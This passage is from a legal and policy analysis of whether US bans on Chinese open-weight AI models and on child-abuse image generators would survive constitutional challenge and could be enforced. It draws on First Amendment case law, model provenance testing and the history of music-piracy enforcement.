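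Under her test, judges look at the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. She rejected the comparison in *Junger* between source code and a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use. She read *Corley* as holding that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected, although code that one programmer shows another can be protected. She also compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated more like a compass than a book, even though they contain information.

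The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed had described its files too vaguely for the judges to tell, and it had turned down a chance to add details.

Most of these factors count against someone who downloads Kimi K3 to run it. The weights are not in a form that people read, and the user loads them into a machine to make it work. A researcher who sends the same files to a colleague so that they can study how the model represents grammar has a better claim. The last factor is less clear, because a model produces sentences when it runs, whereas a gun file is used to make a gun. A judge who cared most about those sentences might find that the First Amendment covers the weights.

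Commentators disagree about whether the ruling helps technology companies. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved companies' chances of protecting their code. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal commentary, calls it "a new obstacle". Both are fair, since a company can now cite the ruling but must prove that its code expresses something.

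The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take it, arguing that the federal appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment protects code. The Court ordered New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Such an order usually means at least one justice is interested, but the Court still declines most such cases. For now, a defendant in Ohio could argue from *Junger* that weights deserve the same protection as source code, while a defendant in New Jersey would first have to show an expressive use.

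### The right to receive information

A person who downloads a model usually wants to learn or make something, so their best argument may be a right to receive information. The Supreme Court recognised that right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which also concerned material from China. A federal law let the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont challenged the requirement over a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him, and the Court struck it down because it burdened the addressee's own First Amendment rights.

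*Lamont* is a serious obstacle to a ban on importing Chinese writing about AI. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 is, for legal purposes, very close to the *Peking Review*, the magazine in that case. The case is harder to apply to the model's weights, because Lamont wanted to read the magazine and people do not read weights.

Four years later, in *Stanley v. Georgia*, the Court gave people extra protection at home. Georgia had convicted Robert Stanley of possessing three obscene films that investigators found in his house. Obscenity is, roughly, offensive sexual material without serious value, and the First Amendment doesn't protect people who sell it. The Court nevertheless reversed the conviction, because a state may not tell a man at home "what books he may read or what films he may watch".

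The justices limited *Stanley* in a footnote, which makes the case less promising than it sounds for someone with a model on a home computer. They wrote that governments could still punish the possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods, which does not normally involve free speech. They also left room for laws against having certain printed or recorded material, such as a federal law on defence information that could be used to injure the United States. A prosecutor could rely on either part, by arguing that weights are more like a gun than a film or that they are recorded material that endangers national security.

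The right recognized in *Stanley* also applies only inside the home, because it depends on the home's privacy. In 1973 the Court held that Congress could ban the import of obscene films even for private use. A person who rents a server in a data centre to run a model probably couldn't rely on *Stanley* either.

If weights did count as speech, a ban on possession would therefore face an objection that Hawley's import ban would avoid. But the 1973 case concerned obscene films, which have no First Amendment protection outside the home. A Chinese model used for homework isn't obscene, so its user could still cite *Lamont* against an import ban.

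### Osborne and Anderegg

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Supreme Court held that states could punish people for having sexual images of real children, even at home. Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures and shrink the market for such images, not to control what Osborne thought. The Court added that the images were a lasting record of the abuse and that abusers used them to seduce other children.

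Computer-made images raised a different problem because they might involve no real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children. The ban included images that were not obscene. The following year, Congress passed a narrower law that covers images of invented children only if the images are obscene.

*United States v. Anderegg* tested that narrower law on AI images. Steven Anderegg allegedly installed the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added components that let it depict genitals. According to the government, he made hundreds of sexual images of children who did not exist and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. A trial judge in Wisconsin dismissed only the possession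 charge.

On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed with the trial judge. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) wrote that the judges had concerns about the lines the Supreme Court had drawn but could not redraw them. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which reproduces the opinion, lists the government's four arguments: that abusers could use the images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real images, and that the police increasingly can't tell real images from fake ones. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002 but left room for stronger evidence linking virtual images to abuse. The Seventh Circuit found, however, that the government had mostly repeated its old arguments.

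The government also argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg had used interstate commerce to get the images. It planned to prove, among other things, that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. That reasoning would help someone who had downloaded a model and was charged only with possessing it, if the model counted as speech.

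Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance, since AI images are now much more realistic than anything available in 2002. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law. If it does, the new rule could be less favourable to people like Anderegg.

*Anderegg* does not establish a right to own an image generator. Prosecutors charged the defendant over the images, not the model, and the production charge is still pending. In those three states, a person may currently have a right to keep an obscene AI image at home but still face prosecution for making it. A law against possessing a specialised generator looks closer to the production charge, because the law's purpose is to stop people from making new images.

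### Holding, running and reading

The constitutional argument against a ban depends on whether the ban covers keeping weights without running them, running them, or reading the model's answers. The argument is strongest for reading.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that Americans have a right to read what an AI model writes, even if no human wrote it. It relies on *Lamont*, *Stanley* and six other Supreme Court cases. It also argues that the government cannot get around this right by restricting models at their source. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book because the law allowed him to be convicted even if he did not know what was in it. Booksellers facing such a law would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would have fewer to read.

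Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that an AI answer isn't protected speech, because nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking. The developer hasn't thought of the answer, the user doesn't know it yet, and the model has no constitutional rights. Salib accepts that users have an interest in reading the answer but thinks the government needs only a genuine and legitimate reason to restrict it.

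Salib's main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak, and the government refused him a visa. The Court upheld the refusal even though the academics wanted to hear him. Other scholars object that immigration cases are special. Salib replies with *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face.

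Salib makes a good case that an AI answer has no protected speaker, but his view that readers get only weak protection is difficult to reconcile with *Lamont*. The publisher of the *Peking Review* was in China and had no more rights than the Belgian, yet the Court struck down the law because it burdened the American addressee. An AI answer is more like a magazine than a visitor at the border or an interview in a prison. Barthold probably has the better argument about reading, though courts haven't resolved the question. He criticises one of the first judges to consider it, who refused in 2025 to dismiss, on free-speech grounds, a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. The case later settled.

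Running a model is less like reading than possessing its weights is. Rozenshtein concedes that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its code is unreadable. He adds that most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud, so they don't need the weights. That argument helps the government less if the law also applies to American companies that host open models, because their customers would lose the service if the companies had to delete the weights.

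Simply storing weights is the hardest activity to defend as speech, because the owner neither says nor reads anything. An archivist preserving a model for historians would have a sympathetic case, as would someone who posts a banned model to protest the ban. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to that protest, but he thinks the government could still win if its reason for the ban was important and unrelated to the message.

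### Would a ban on Chinese models pass?

If weights aren't speech and the law doesn't burden what people read, Congress could easily defend an import ban. It has wide power over foreign trade, and nobody has a constitutional right to import ordinary goods. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on importing low-quality tea.

Otherwise a court has to choose between intermediate and strict scrutiny. To pass intermediate scrutiny, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law drawn narrowly to serve it. The choice often depends on why the government acted. Lawfare compares safety rules for models to a ban on fires during a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. A ban on fires at protests against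 the governor would be judged differently because it would target the protesters' message.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to ruling on a ban on Chinese software. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law. TikTok collected data on about 170 million American users, and the government feared that China could make TikTok's parent company hand the data over. The Court deferred to Congress's judgment about that danger and said Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive means of addressing it.

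The government had also argued that China could secretly change what users saw. The Court upheld the law without relying on that argument, and Justice Gorsuch was glad it did so. The Court also stressed that its decision was narrow and that a law aimed at a different speaker would need separate analysis.

The TikTok decision would help Congress ban DeepSeek's own app, but it offers much less support for a ban on weights, because a copy running offline sends no data to China. TikTok could also have stayed available under a new owner, at least in theory, whereas Hawley's ban would still apply to a model built in China if its owner changed.

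The remaining concerns, security flaws and dependence on China, are unrelated to the model's political output. If Congress had good evidence of such flaws, it might persuade a court to uphold restrictions on Chinese models in power stations or banks. A ban that also applied to a student's offline laptop would be much harder to justify. The result under intermediate scrutiny would be uncertain, though judges usually give the government considerable deference on national security.

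The government would have a much weaker case if the ban aimed to keep Americans from reading Chinese propaganda. Many Chinese models avoid or distort topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, but a ban for that reason would restrict speech because of its content and conflict with *Lamont*. A law can still survive strict scrutiny in a national-security case. In December 2024 an appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied to the TikTok law and upheld the law. But that court had an extensive record about one company, while Hawley's bill covers every AI developer in China.

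The bill's clearest constitutional defect is that it covers more than weights. It also bans people from importing Chinese textbooks and papers or sharing research with Chinese universities. Those bans restrict ordinary speech on a particular subject, so a court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny and strike both down. The court might still leave the ban on weights in place.

Licensing would not necessarily make Hawley's bill constitutional, because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints on speech. Mark and Scher think a well-designed licensing system for releasing models could survive, partly because it would include procedural safeguards. Hawley's bill mentions import licences but contains no criteria for granting them, which resembles the unchecked discretion the judges in *Bernstein* objected to.

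### Would a ban on specialised image generators pass?

A ban based on a model's purpose has a better chance of surviving because nobody has a right to make or share sexual images of real children. The government could defend a ban on models built to make those images as a ban on equipment for committing a crime. Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, *Osborne* shows that protecting real victims can justify punishing possession at home.

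The link to real children is clearest for models adapted to generate images of a particular victim. In 2002 the Supreme Court did not decide whether the government could ban pictures altered to put a real child into a sexual scene, but it said such pictures "implicate the interests of real children". Several appeals courts have since allowed prosecutions for them. A model that can put a specific child into any number of new images threatens the same interests.

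A model that draws only invented children is a harder case. If its images would be obscene, the government can punish people for making and distributing them, which gives it a fairly good reason to ban the model. A defendant would reply that *Anderegg* protects possessing the images at home, and that this right means little if people can't have the tools to make them. Older Supreme Court cases weaken that reply because they held that a right to keep obscene material does not create a right to buy, import or transport it.

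Courts would be more likely to strike down the ban if it extended to tools for making images that are neither obscene nor based on real children. The Supreme Court held in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002) that the First Amendment protects such images. Britain's section 46A covers tools for making some drawings and cartoons, so a US statute copied from it might ban tools for making protected images. A statute would be safer if it covered only models made or adapted to produce obscene images of children or sexual images of real children.

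The table gives the likely outcome for each kind of ban, and the last column lists the decided cases that support each prediction.

| What the law bans | If the First Amendment doesn't apply | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Nearest decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing or having any Chinese model | Passes | Uncertain; weakest for offline home use | Probably fails | *TikTok*, *Lamont*, *Stanley* |
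| Importing Chinese books and papers on AI | Not a realistic possibility | Unlikely to be the test | Almost certainly fails | *Lamont* |
| Having a generator adapted to depict real children | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | *Osborne* |
| Having a generator adapted for obscene images of invented children | Passes | Probably passes | Uncertain | *Stanley*, *Anderegg* |
| Having a generator adapted for images that are neither obscene nor of real children | Passes | Uncertain | Probably fails | *Free Speech Coalition* |

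### What must the accused have known?

A defendant who lost every argument about speech could still win if they didn't know their conduct was illegal. Hawley's bill, S. 321, would require the government to prove that an illegal import was willful before anyone went to prison. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), which concerned an unlicensed gun dealer, the Supreme Court held that "willfully" required him to know that his conduct was unlawful but not which law it broke. A hobbyist who imported a Chinese model after reading that Congress had banned them could therefore be guilty without having heard of S. 321.

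Some statutes have no explicit knowledge requirement. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found an altered rifle in Harold Staples's home that could fire automatically. Federal law required owners to register such guns, and those who didn't faced up to ten years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically for him. The Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. Millions of Americans lawfully own ordinary rifles, and the justices did not think Congress had meant to imprison people who made an honest mistake about one.

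The same reasoning would protect someone who downloaded a merged image model without knowing that one component was a banned generator. Image models are common and mostly lawful, so owning one gives a person no reason to suspect a crime. The reasoning would not protect someone who knowingly possessed a model made to produce abuse images. In a 1971 case about unregistered hand grenades, the Court held that the owner needed to know only that he had grenades to be guilty, because nobody should be surprised to learn that the law regulates grenades.

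*Staples* interprets a statute and does not create a constitutional right, so a legislature could override it with clear wording. The Constitution would still limit such a law, especially if the First Amendment covers weights. Under *Smith*, the bookseller's case, a state cannot punish people for having obscene books without any proof that they knew what was in them. In the 2002 case on computer-made images, the Court saw "serious constitutional difficulties" in making defendants prove that their speech was lawful. Section 46A makes the accused prove ignorance, so a US version would invite the same objection.

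*Lambert v. California* (1957) covers people who do not know a law exists. Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police if they stayed in the city more than five days. Virginia Lambert had lived there more than seven years without registering. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction for failing to register because she had done nothing except remain in the city, and there was no evidence that she knew or probably would have known about the duty.

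A person who had lawfully downloaded a Chinese model years before a possession ban would be in a similar position to the defendant in *Lambert*. Courts have rarely extended that decision, however, and a widely reported ban would give most owners a reason to check the law. People who knew about the ban could not keep the file merely because they had acquired it lawfully. In 1925 the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against possessing alcohol even when the owner had bought it before the ban.

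### Is Hawley's bill too vague?

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Defense Distributed also argued that the law was vague, claiming that nobody could know which files "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun. The Third Circuit disagreed because the law covered only digital models and similar instructions that could be used for that particular purpose. Whether a file can be used that way is a factual question for a jury, which should acquit if the evidence is doubtful.

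Hawley's bill uses a similar phrase, "could be used to contribute to", without the same limits. New Jersey's law excludes nearly all computer files, but almost any technical work could contribute something to AI, including a Chinese paper on cooling data centres or a better battery. It isn't clear how remote the contribution may be, and a prosecutor could choose almost any case.

The bill's definition of AI is far too broad for its purpose but not especially vague, since a reader can see that it covers even spreadsheets. Breadth matters more under the First Amendment, because a court can strike down a law that restricts a substantial amount of protected speech.

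The phrase "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China" clearly covers DeepSeek's original models, but whether it covers many derivatives is uncertain. The owner of s1-32B, which American researchers trained from a Chinese model, might know the model's full history and still be unable to tell whether the ban applied. This is the better vagueness argument because the doubt is about what the law means, not about the evidence. Someone who downloaded DeepSeek's own weights from China probably couldn't make this argument, because courts generally reject vagueness claims from people whose conduct a law clearly covers.

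The word "willfully" would also help the government, because a person who knows that an import is illegal can hardly complain that the law gave no warning. The civil penalties don't require willfulness, and a court can strike down a fine for vagueness too. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside penalties on television broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had not given them fair notice of a stricter rule on indecency. The Commerce Department could avoid much of the vagueness problem by defining derivative models and listing the banned ones in its rules.

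### State protections

Under the Montana Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, the state can restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Act's definition of computing resources includes software and machine learning, so it almost certainly covers weights. Legislators in other states have proposed similar laws.

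The Act gives a Montanan a strong argument against a state or local ban on Chinese models, without having to prove that weights are speech. It would help someone with an illegal image generator much less, because it protects lawful uses and expressly recognises a compelling interest in protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful synthetic content. That example concerns distribution, so the state would have to extend it to justify a ban on possession.

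Montana's legislature could repeal the Act or override it with a later law. The state constitution is harder to change, and it also protects privacy unless the state shows a compelling interest. A Montanan could cite that provision against a state law on files kept at home. Neither protection would stop a federal prosecution, because valid federal law overrides state law. If Congress passed Hawley's bill and the courts upheld it, a user in Montana would face the same 20-year maximum as anyone else.

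## Could such a law be enforced?

Prosecutors could probably convict a few people a year, mostly people who were already suspected of another crime or had talked publicly about their models. To reach most owners, the police would have to search a very large number of private computers. A ban on Chinese models would be harder to enforce than the UK's ban on generators of child abuse images. British police would often find a banned generator on a computer they had seized because of the images, but police would have no reason to search the computer of someone who uses Kimi K3 for homework.

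### How many copies exist?

Nobody knows how many people hold a Chinese open-weight model. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026), a story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Hugging Face data showing more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures count downloads rather than people, so a company server that fetches the same model every night adds about 180 to the total in six months.

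The House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 reported that these models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the same share for the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models, so the committees' figure was probably nine months old when they published it in November. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

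Most downloads are of models small enough for a phone or laptop. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer figures, says models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. A large model can still spread quickly. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, showed 410,100 downloads of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 within about a month of its release in September 2026.

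The number of derivative models is also growing. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer count of 151,448 models built on Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, puts the total at more than 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba's own team claims more than 300,000, presumably because it counts differently.

An agency would not have to watch every model on Hugging Face, since about 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. That is still some 44,000 models, and their origins are often unclear. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributed about half of all downloads to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country.

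### Learning that someone has a model

The best evidence of a download is the hosting site's log, which can show the time, the file and the internet address that requested it. Hugging Face is an American company, so investigators could subpoena its logs, usually without having to convince a judge that a crime had occurred. They could then ask the internet provider which customer had that address. However, Hugging Face doesn't require an account for most models, so the log may contain no name. If the downloader used a VPN, the log would show the VPN company's address instead. The log of a download from ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, would be in China.

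Under Hawley's import ban, the government would also need delivery records showing that the file came from a server abroad, and companies may not keep them for long.

File-sharing networks are easier to watch because anyone who downloads a file over BitTorrent can see the addresses of others sharing it, so an investigator can join and record those addresses. The police might also learn about a model from a forum post, an angry former partner or a colleague. But a person who copies a model from a friend's memory stick and runs it offline leaves no record with any company. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that even a large business can run downloaded weights in a data centre with no outside connection, which limits what regulators can see.

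Two House committees had trouble tracking companies' use of Chinese AI models, even though companies are much easier to investigate than private individuals. The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, businesses and academics. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) reports that the committees also examined where the models came from and how companies acquire them.

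The committees concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track, partly because downloading a model requires no commercial relationship with its developer. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid Chinese developers or kept commercial agreements with them, so there were no invoices or contracts to find. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as costing at least $5,000 to run, a threshold that most hobbyist use would fall below.

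Bot Mutiny reports that the committees called their case studies of the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". The case studies are good evidence that tracking is difficult, but they can't establish how common Chinese models are across the economy. They also show how much the committees depended on companies' answers. A private person suspected of a crime could refuse to answer the same questions.

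The chairmen's recommendations are for governments and businesses. Among them, Smalley lists a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Bot Mutiny adds that the proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work would allow narrow waivers. None of the recommendations that Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe would penalise an individual for having a model at home. A bill of materials could help an agency find Chinese models in commercial software, but not on a personal laptop, which wouldn't have one.

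### Getting a warrant

American police normally need a warrant to search a home or a computer, and a judge will issue one only if there is probable cause, roughly a fair chance that the search will find evidence of a crime. A log showing that a household downloaded a banned file from abroad would often be enough, since judges regularly accept an internet address and the customer's name in cases about child abuse images. The evidence doesn't have to be very recent. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a search seven months after a download in *United States v. Seiver* (2012), because files usually stay on a computer and experts can often recover deleted ones.

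A vaguer tip, such as a neighbour's report that someone uses DeepSeek, would be weaker. Hawley's bill would allow that person to use the model through an American host or run a copy downloaded before the ban, so the police would need some evidence of an illegal import.

Even with a warrant, investigators may be unable to read an encrypted disk. American courts disagree about whether a suspect can be forced to reveal a password. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Indiana have protected suspects who refused, while those of Massachusetts and New Jersey have allowed orders to unlock devices. In Britain, a person who refuses a lawful demand for a key can go to prison for up to two years, or up to five in a case about child abuse images. Refusing could therefore lead to a conviction even if nobody ever found out what was on the disk.

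### Matching an exact copy

Once investigators can read the disk, the simplest way to identify a model is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 ones and zeros, and the same file always gives the same string. There are about 10^77 possible strings, so the chance that two different files share one by accident is negligible. Police already use lists of hashes to find known abuse images without opening every picture on a computer.

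Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, so a renamed but otherwise unaltered copy of Kimi K3 would still match the original's hash. But SHA-256 is designed so that changing even one bit of a file produces a completely different hash. If someone changed one of the model's 2.78 trillion parameters, the model would behave in practically the same way, but the altered file would no longer match. Most people who changed a file would not be trying to hide it. They might convert it to a format their software can read, or quantize it to fit on a gaming graphics card.

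For photographs, companies have developed looser fingerprints that survive resizing and small edits. Researchers have tried something similar for models by hiding a mark, called a watermark, in the weights. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks meant to survive in a model's output can become undetectable after the model is quantized, fine-tuned, merged or pruned. Someone who trains or changes the model also has to add the watermark, and a Chinese developer has little reason to help American prosecutors.

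### Testing a model's ancestry

A better way to identify altered copies is to test whether two models share an ancestor. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them. Fine-tuning usually changes the trained weights only a little, so a derivative keeps many traces of the original. Two models that started from different random weights don't share these traces, even if they were trained on the same text.

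Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford built a test on this fact in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). A model contains many units whose order doesn't matter, so the tester can shuffle them without changing any answer. The tester first measures how closely the suspect model matches the banned one, then shuffles one model many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than the shuffled ones. The tester then calculates

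p = (1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + total number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles matches as well as the original, p is 1 in 1,000. If the models were unrelated and the test's assumptions held, a result that extreme would occur by chance at most once in 1,000 tests. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. They also developed a second test for models that someone has disguised. It worked well in their experiments but lacks the same mathematical guarantee.

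Investigators could also use a model's answers alone to test whether it was derived from a banned model, which would be useful if it were running on someone else's server. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tried such a test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Of the models it flagged, 90–95% were derivatives, and it found 80–90% of all the derivatives. False positives would make up a larger share of flagged models if banned derivatives were rarer than in the experiment. The test is accurate enough to justify a closer look, but not nearly accurate enough to prove a crime by itself.

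| What the owner did to the model | Exact file matching | Testing the weights for a shared ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed it | Works | Works |
| Stored changes in a separate add-on file | Works on the original file | Works |
| Quantized it or changed its format | Fails | Should usually work |
| Fine-tuned it | Fails | Works in published tests |
| Merged it with several other models | Fails | Uncertain, especially how much came from each |
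| Trained a new model on its answers | Fails | Mostly fails, because the new model need not share any weights |

Casper and colleagues list merging, distillation and deliberate concealment among the unsolved problems. They also say that mapping the family tree of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A police laboratory would have the easier task of comparing one seized file with a list of banned models. Identifying an ordinary fine-tuned copy may therefore be one of the easier steps in enforcing the law. American judges often consider error rates when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, and a defence lawyer would point out that the published tests cover far fewer models than people use.

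A positive test result shows that two models are related, but not which came first or where either was developed. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones. The test could confirm that such a model is related to a Chinese one, but whether it counts as Chinese under Hawley's bill is a legal question the test could not settle.

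### Proving knowledge

To imprison someone under Hawley's bill, prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew the import was illegal. A computer often contains evidence of this, such as messages to friends, searches for news about the ban and a record of typed commands. Someone who typed the name "moonshotai/Kimi-K3" an hour after reading about the ban would struggle to claim ignorance. Without such evidence, prosecutors might have only the file and its date.

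It is harder to prove that someone knew a model was Chinese when the model is a derivative. Bot Mutiny reports that in 2026 Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the base model. Anysphere's customers didn't receive the weights, but if the company had published them under the same name, an American who downloaded them would have had no obvious reason to suspect a Chinese origin.

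Several people, such as roommates, visitors or teenagers, may also share one internet connection, so a download log doesn't identify the person responsible. Investigators would check who had an account on the computer and who was home at the time. Proving knowledge would be less of a problem for British prosecutors, because section 46A requires the accused to prove ignorance.

The Commerce Department could avoid much of this work by seeking civil fines, which Hawley's bill allows without proof of knowledge. In principle, the department could start from download logs and write to thousands of people. It would still need evidence that each person had imported something, and the logs would include many who had not. Some innocent people might pay anyway, as some did after receiving DirecTV's demand letters.

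### Could the government go after hosts instead?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that enforcement is more practical than critics claim. Bad actors would need to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could reach all these companies. He says a ban would also drive the models underground, where ordinary users and businesses would find them as unattractive as other things sold on the dark web. He compares such a ban to gun and copyright laws, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

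MacCarthy wants the government to test both open and closed models and to ban only the dangerous ones that fail. He calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea". His argument is mostly about companies that host or run models, so it gives little support to prosecuting someone for keeping a copy.

He quotes the opposing view from Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Peng thinks a US ban would stop honest companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the files. A server with a 10-gigabit connection could download even the largest models in minutes. All 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 would take about 21 minutes. A home user would need much longer for a model that size, but could quickly get the small models that make up most downloads.

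Peng and MacCarthy are each partly right. Peng is right that a ban can't recall existing copies, and MacCarthy overlooks both those copies and BitTorrent. But most people don't want to hunt for a model on an unfamiliar site, and a business would rarely risk a fine to save money on software. Few people can run Kimi K3 without renting someone else's machines, so a rule for cloud companies, which is close to what Khawam argues for with controls at chokepoints, could prevent much of its use. It would do almost nothing about a small image generator on a home computer.

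MacCarthy accepts that companies and servers outside US jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and he proposes cooperation with China. Cooperation is plausible for a model that helps people make biological weapons, since both governments have reasons to fear it. But China would have no such reason to help the United States enforce a ban on all Chinese models.

The US government may also be able to reduce the use of Chinese models without banning them. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that officials hoped to use purchasing rules, the threat of Entity List action and public pressure to make American companies drop Chinese models. According to the article, individuals could get around a block on DeepSeek's app with a VPN, but limits on app stores and payments would still make the app harder to use.

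### What happened when the music industry sued users

The American record industry's lawsuits are probably the best evidence of what happens when ordinary people face penalties for common online behaviour. In September 2003 the industry's trade association sued 261 people for sharing songs. Record companies had sued or threatened about 35,000 people by the time they gave up mass lawsuits in December 2008.

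At first, the campaign seemed to work well. In surveys by the Pew Internet Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% that winter. By February 2004 it had risen to 18%, though some of these people were using new legal services. The true fall was probably smaller, because people who had read about the lawsuits may have been less willing to admit to downloading.

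Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided that problem in a 2006 study by tracking the files that more than 2,000 people were actually sharing. People shared fewer files after the legal threats, and those who had shared many reacted differently from those who had shared few. But plenty of music remained available. An agency might take some encouragement from this if it wanted fewer people to openly distribute a model, but much less if it wanted the model to disappear.

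The record companies could also find people to sue, because those people were offering songs on a public network. Someone who downloads a model and never shares it is much harder to find.

### France's warning letters

France tried milder penalties on a much larger scale. A 2009 law created an agency called HADOPI, which emailed internet customers whose connections had been used to share copyrighted works. If it happened again within six months, the agency sent a registered letter. After a third time, it could refer the case to prosecutors, and a court could impose a fine of up to €1,500. At first, the court could also cut off the customer's internet access for up to a month.

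The law made customers responsible for securing their internet connections, so prosecutors didn't have to prove which user of a shared connection had downloaded the file. A similar rule would make a model ban easier to enforce, but it would punish people for what a guest did, which is hard to justify when the penalty is prison.

HADOPI sent more than ten million warnings in its first decade. French courts ordered only one suspension of internet access, for 15 days in June 2013, and the government abolished that penalty the next month. By 2020, the agency had cost about €82 million in public money, while courts had imposed about €87,000 in fines.

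Researchers disagree about whether the warnings worked. The fines don't settle the question, since people who stopped after the first email were never fined. Brett Danaher and colleagues (2014) compared iTunes music sales in France with those in five other European countries and estimated that the law raised French song sales by 22.5% and album sales by 25%. Much of the increase came while the public was debating the law, before the agency had sent any warnings. Michael Arnold and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 2,000 French internet users and found no significant effect on whether people pirated. Some users who knew other pirates had switched to methods that HADOPI did not monitor.

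The two results can both be true if publicity persuaded some people to buy more music while committed pirates changed their methods. French listeners had an easy legal alternative, which probably mattered. A ban on Chinese models would be more likely to change behaviour if Americans could download domestic models that were equally good and free, which is partly why the House chairmen want to build them.

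### Compliance when people already own the thing

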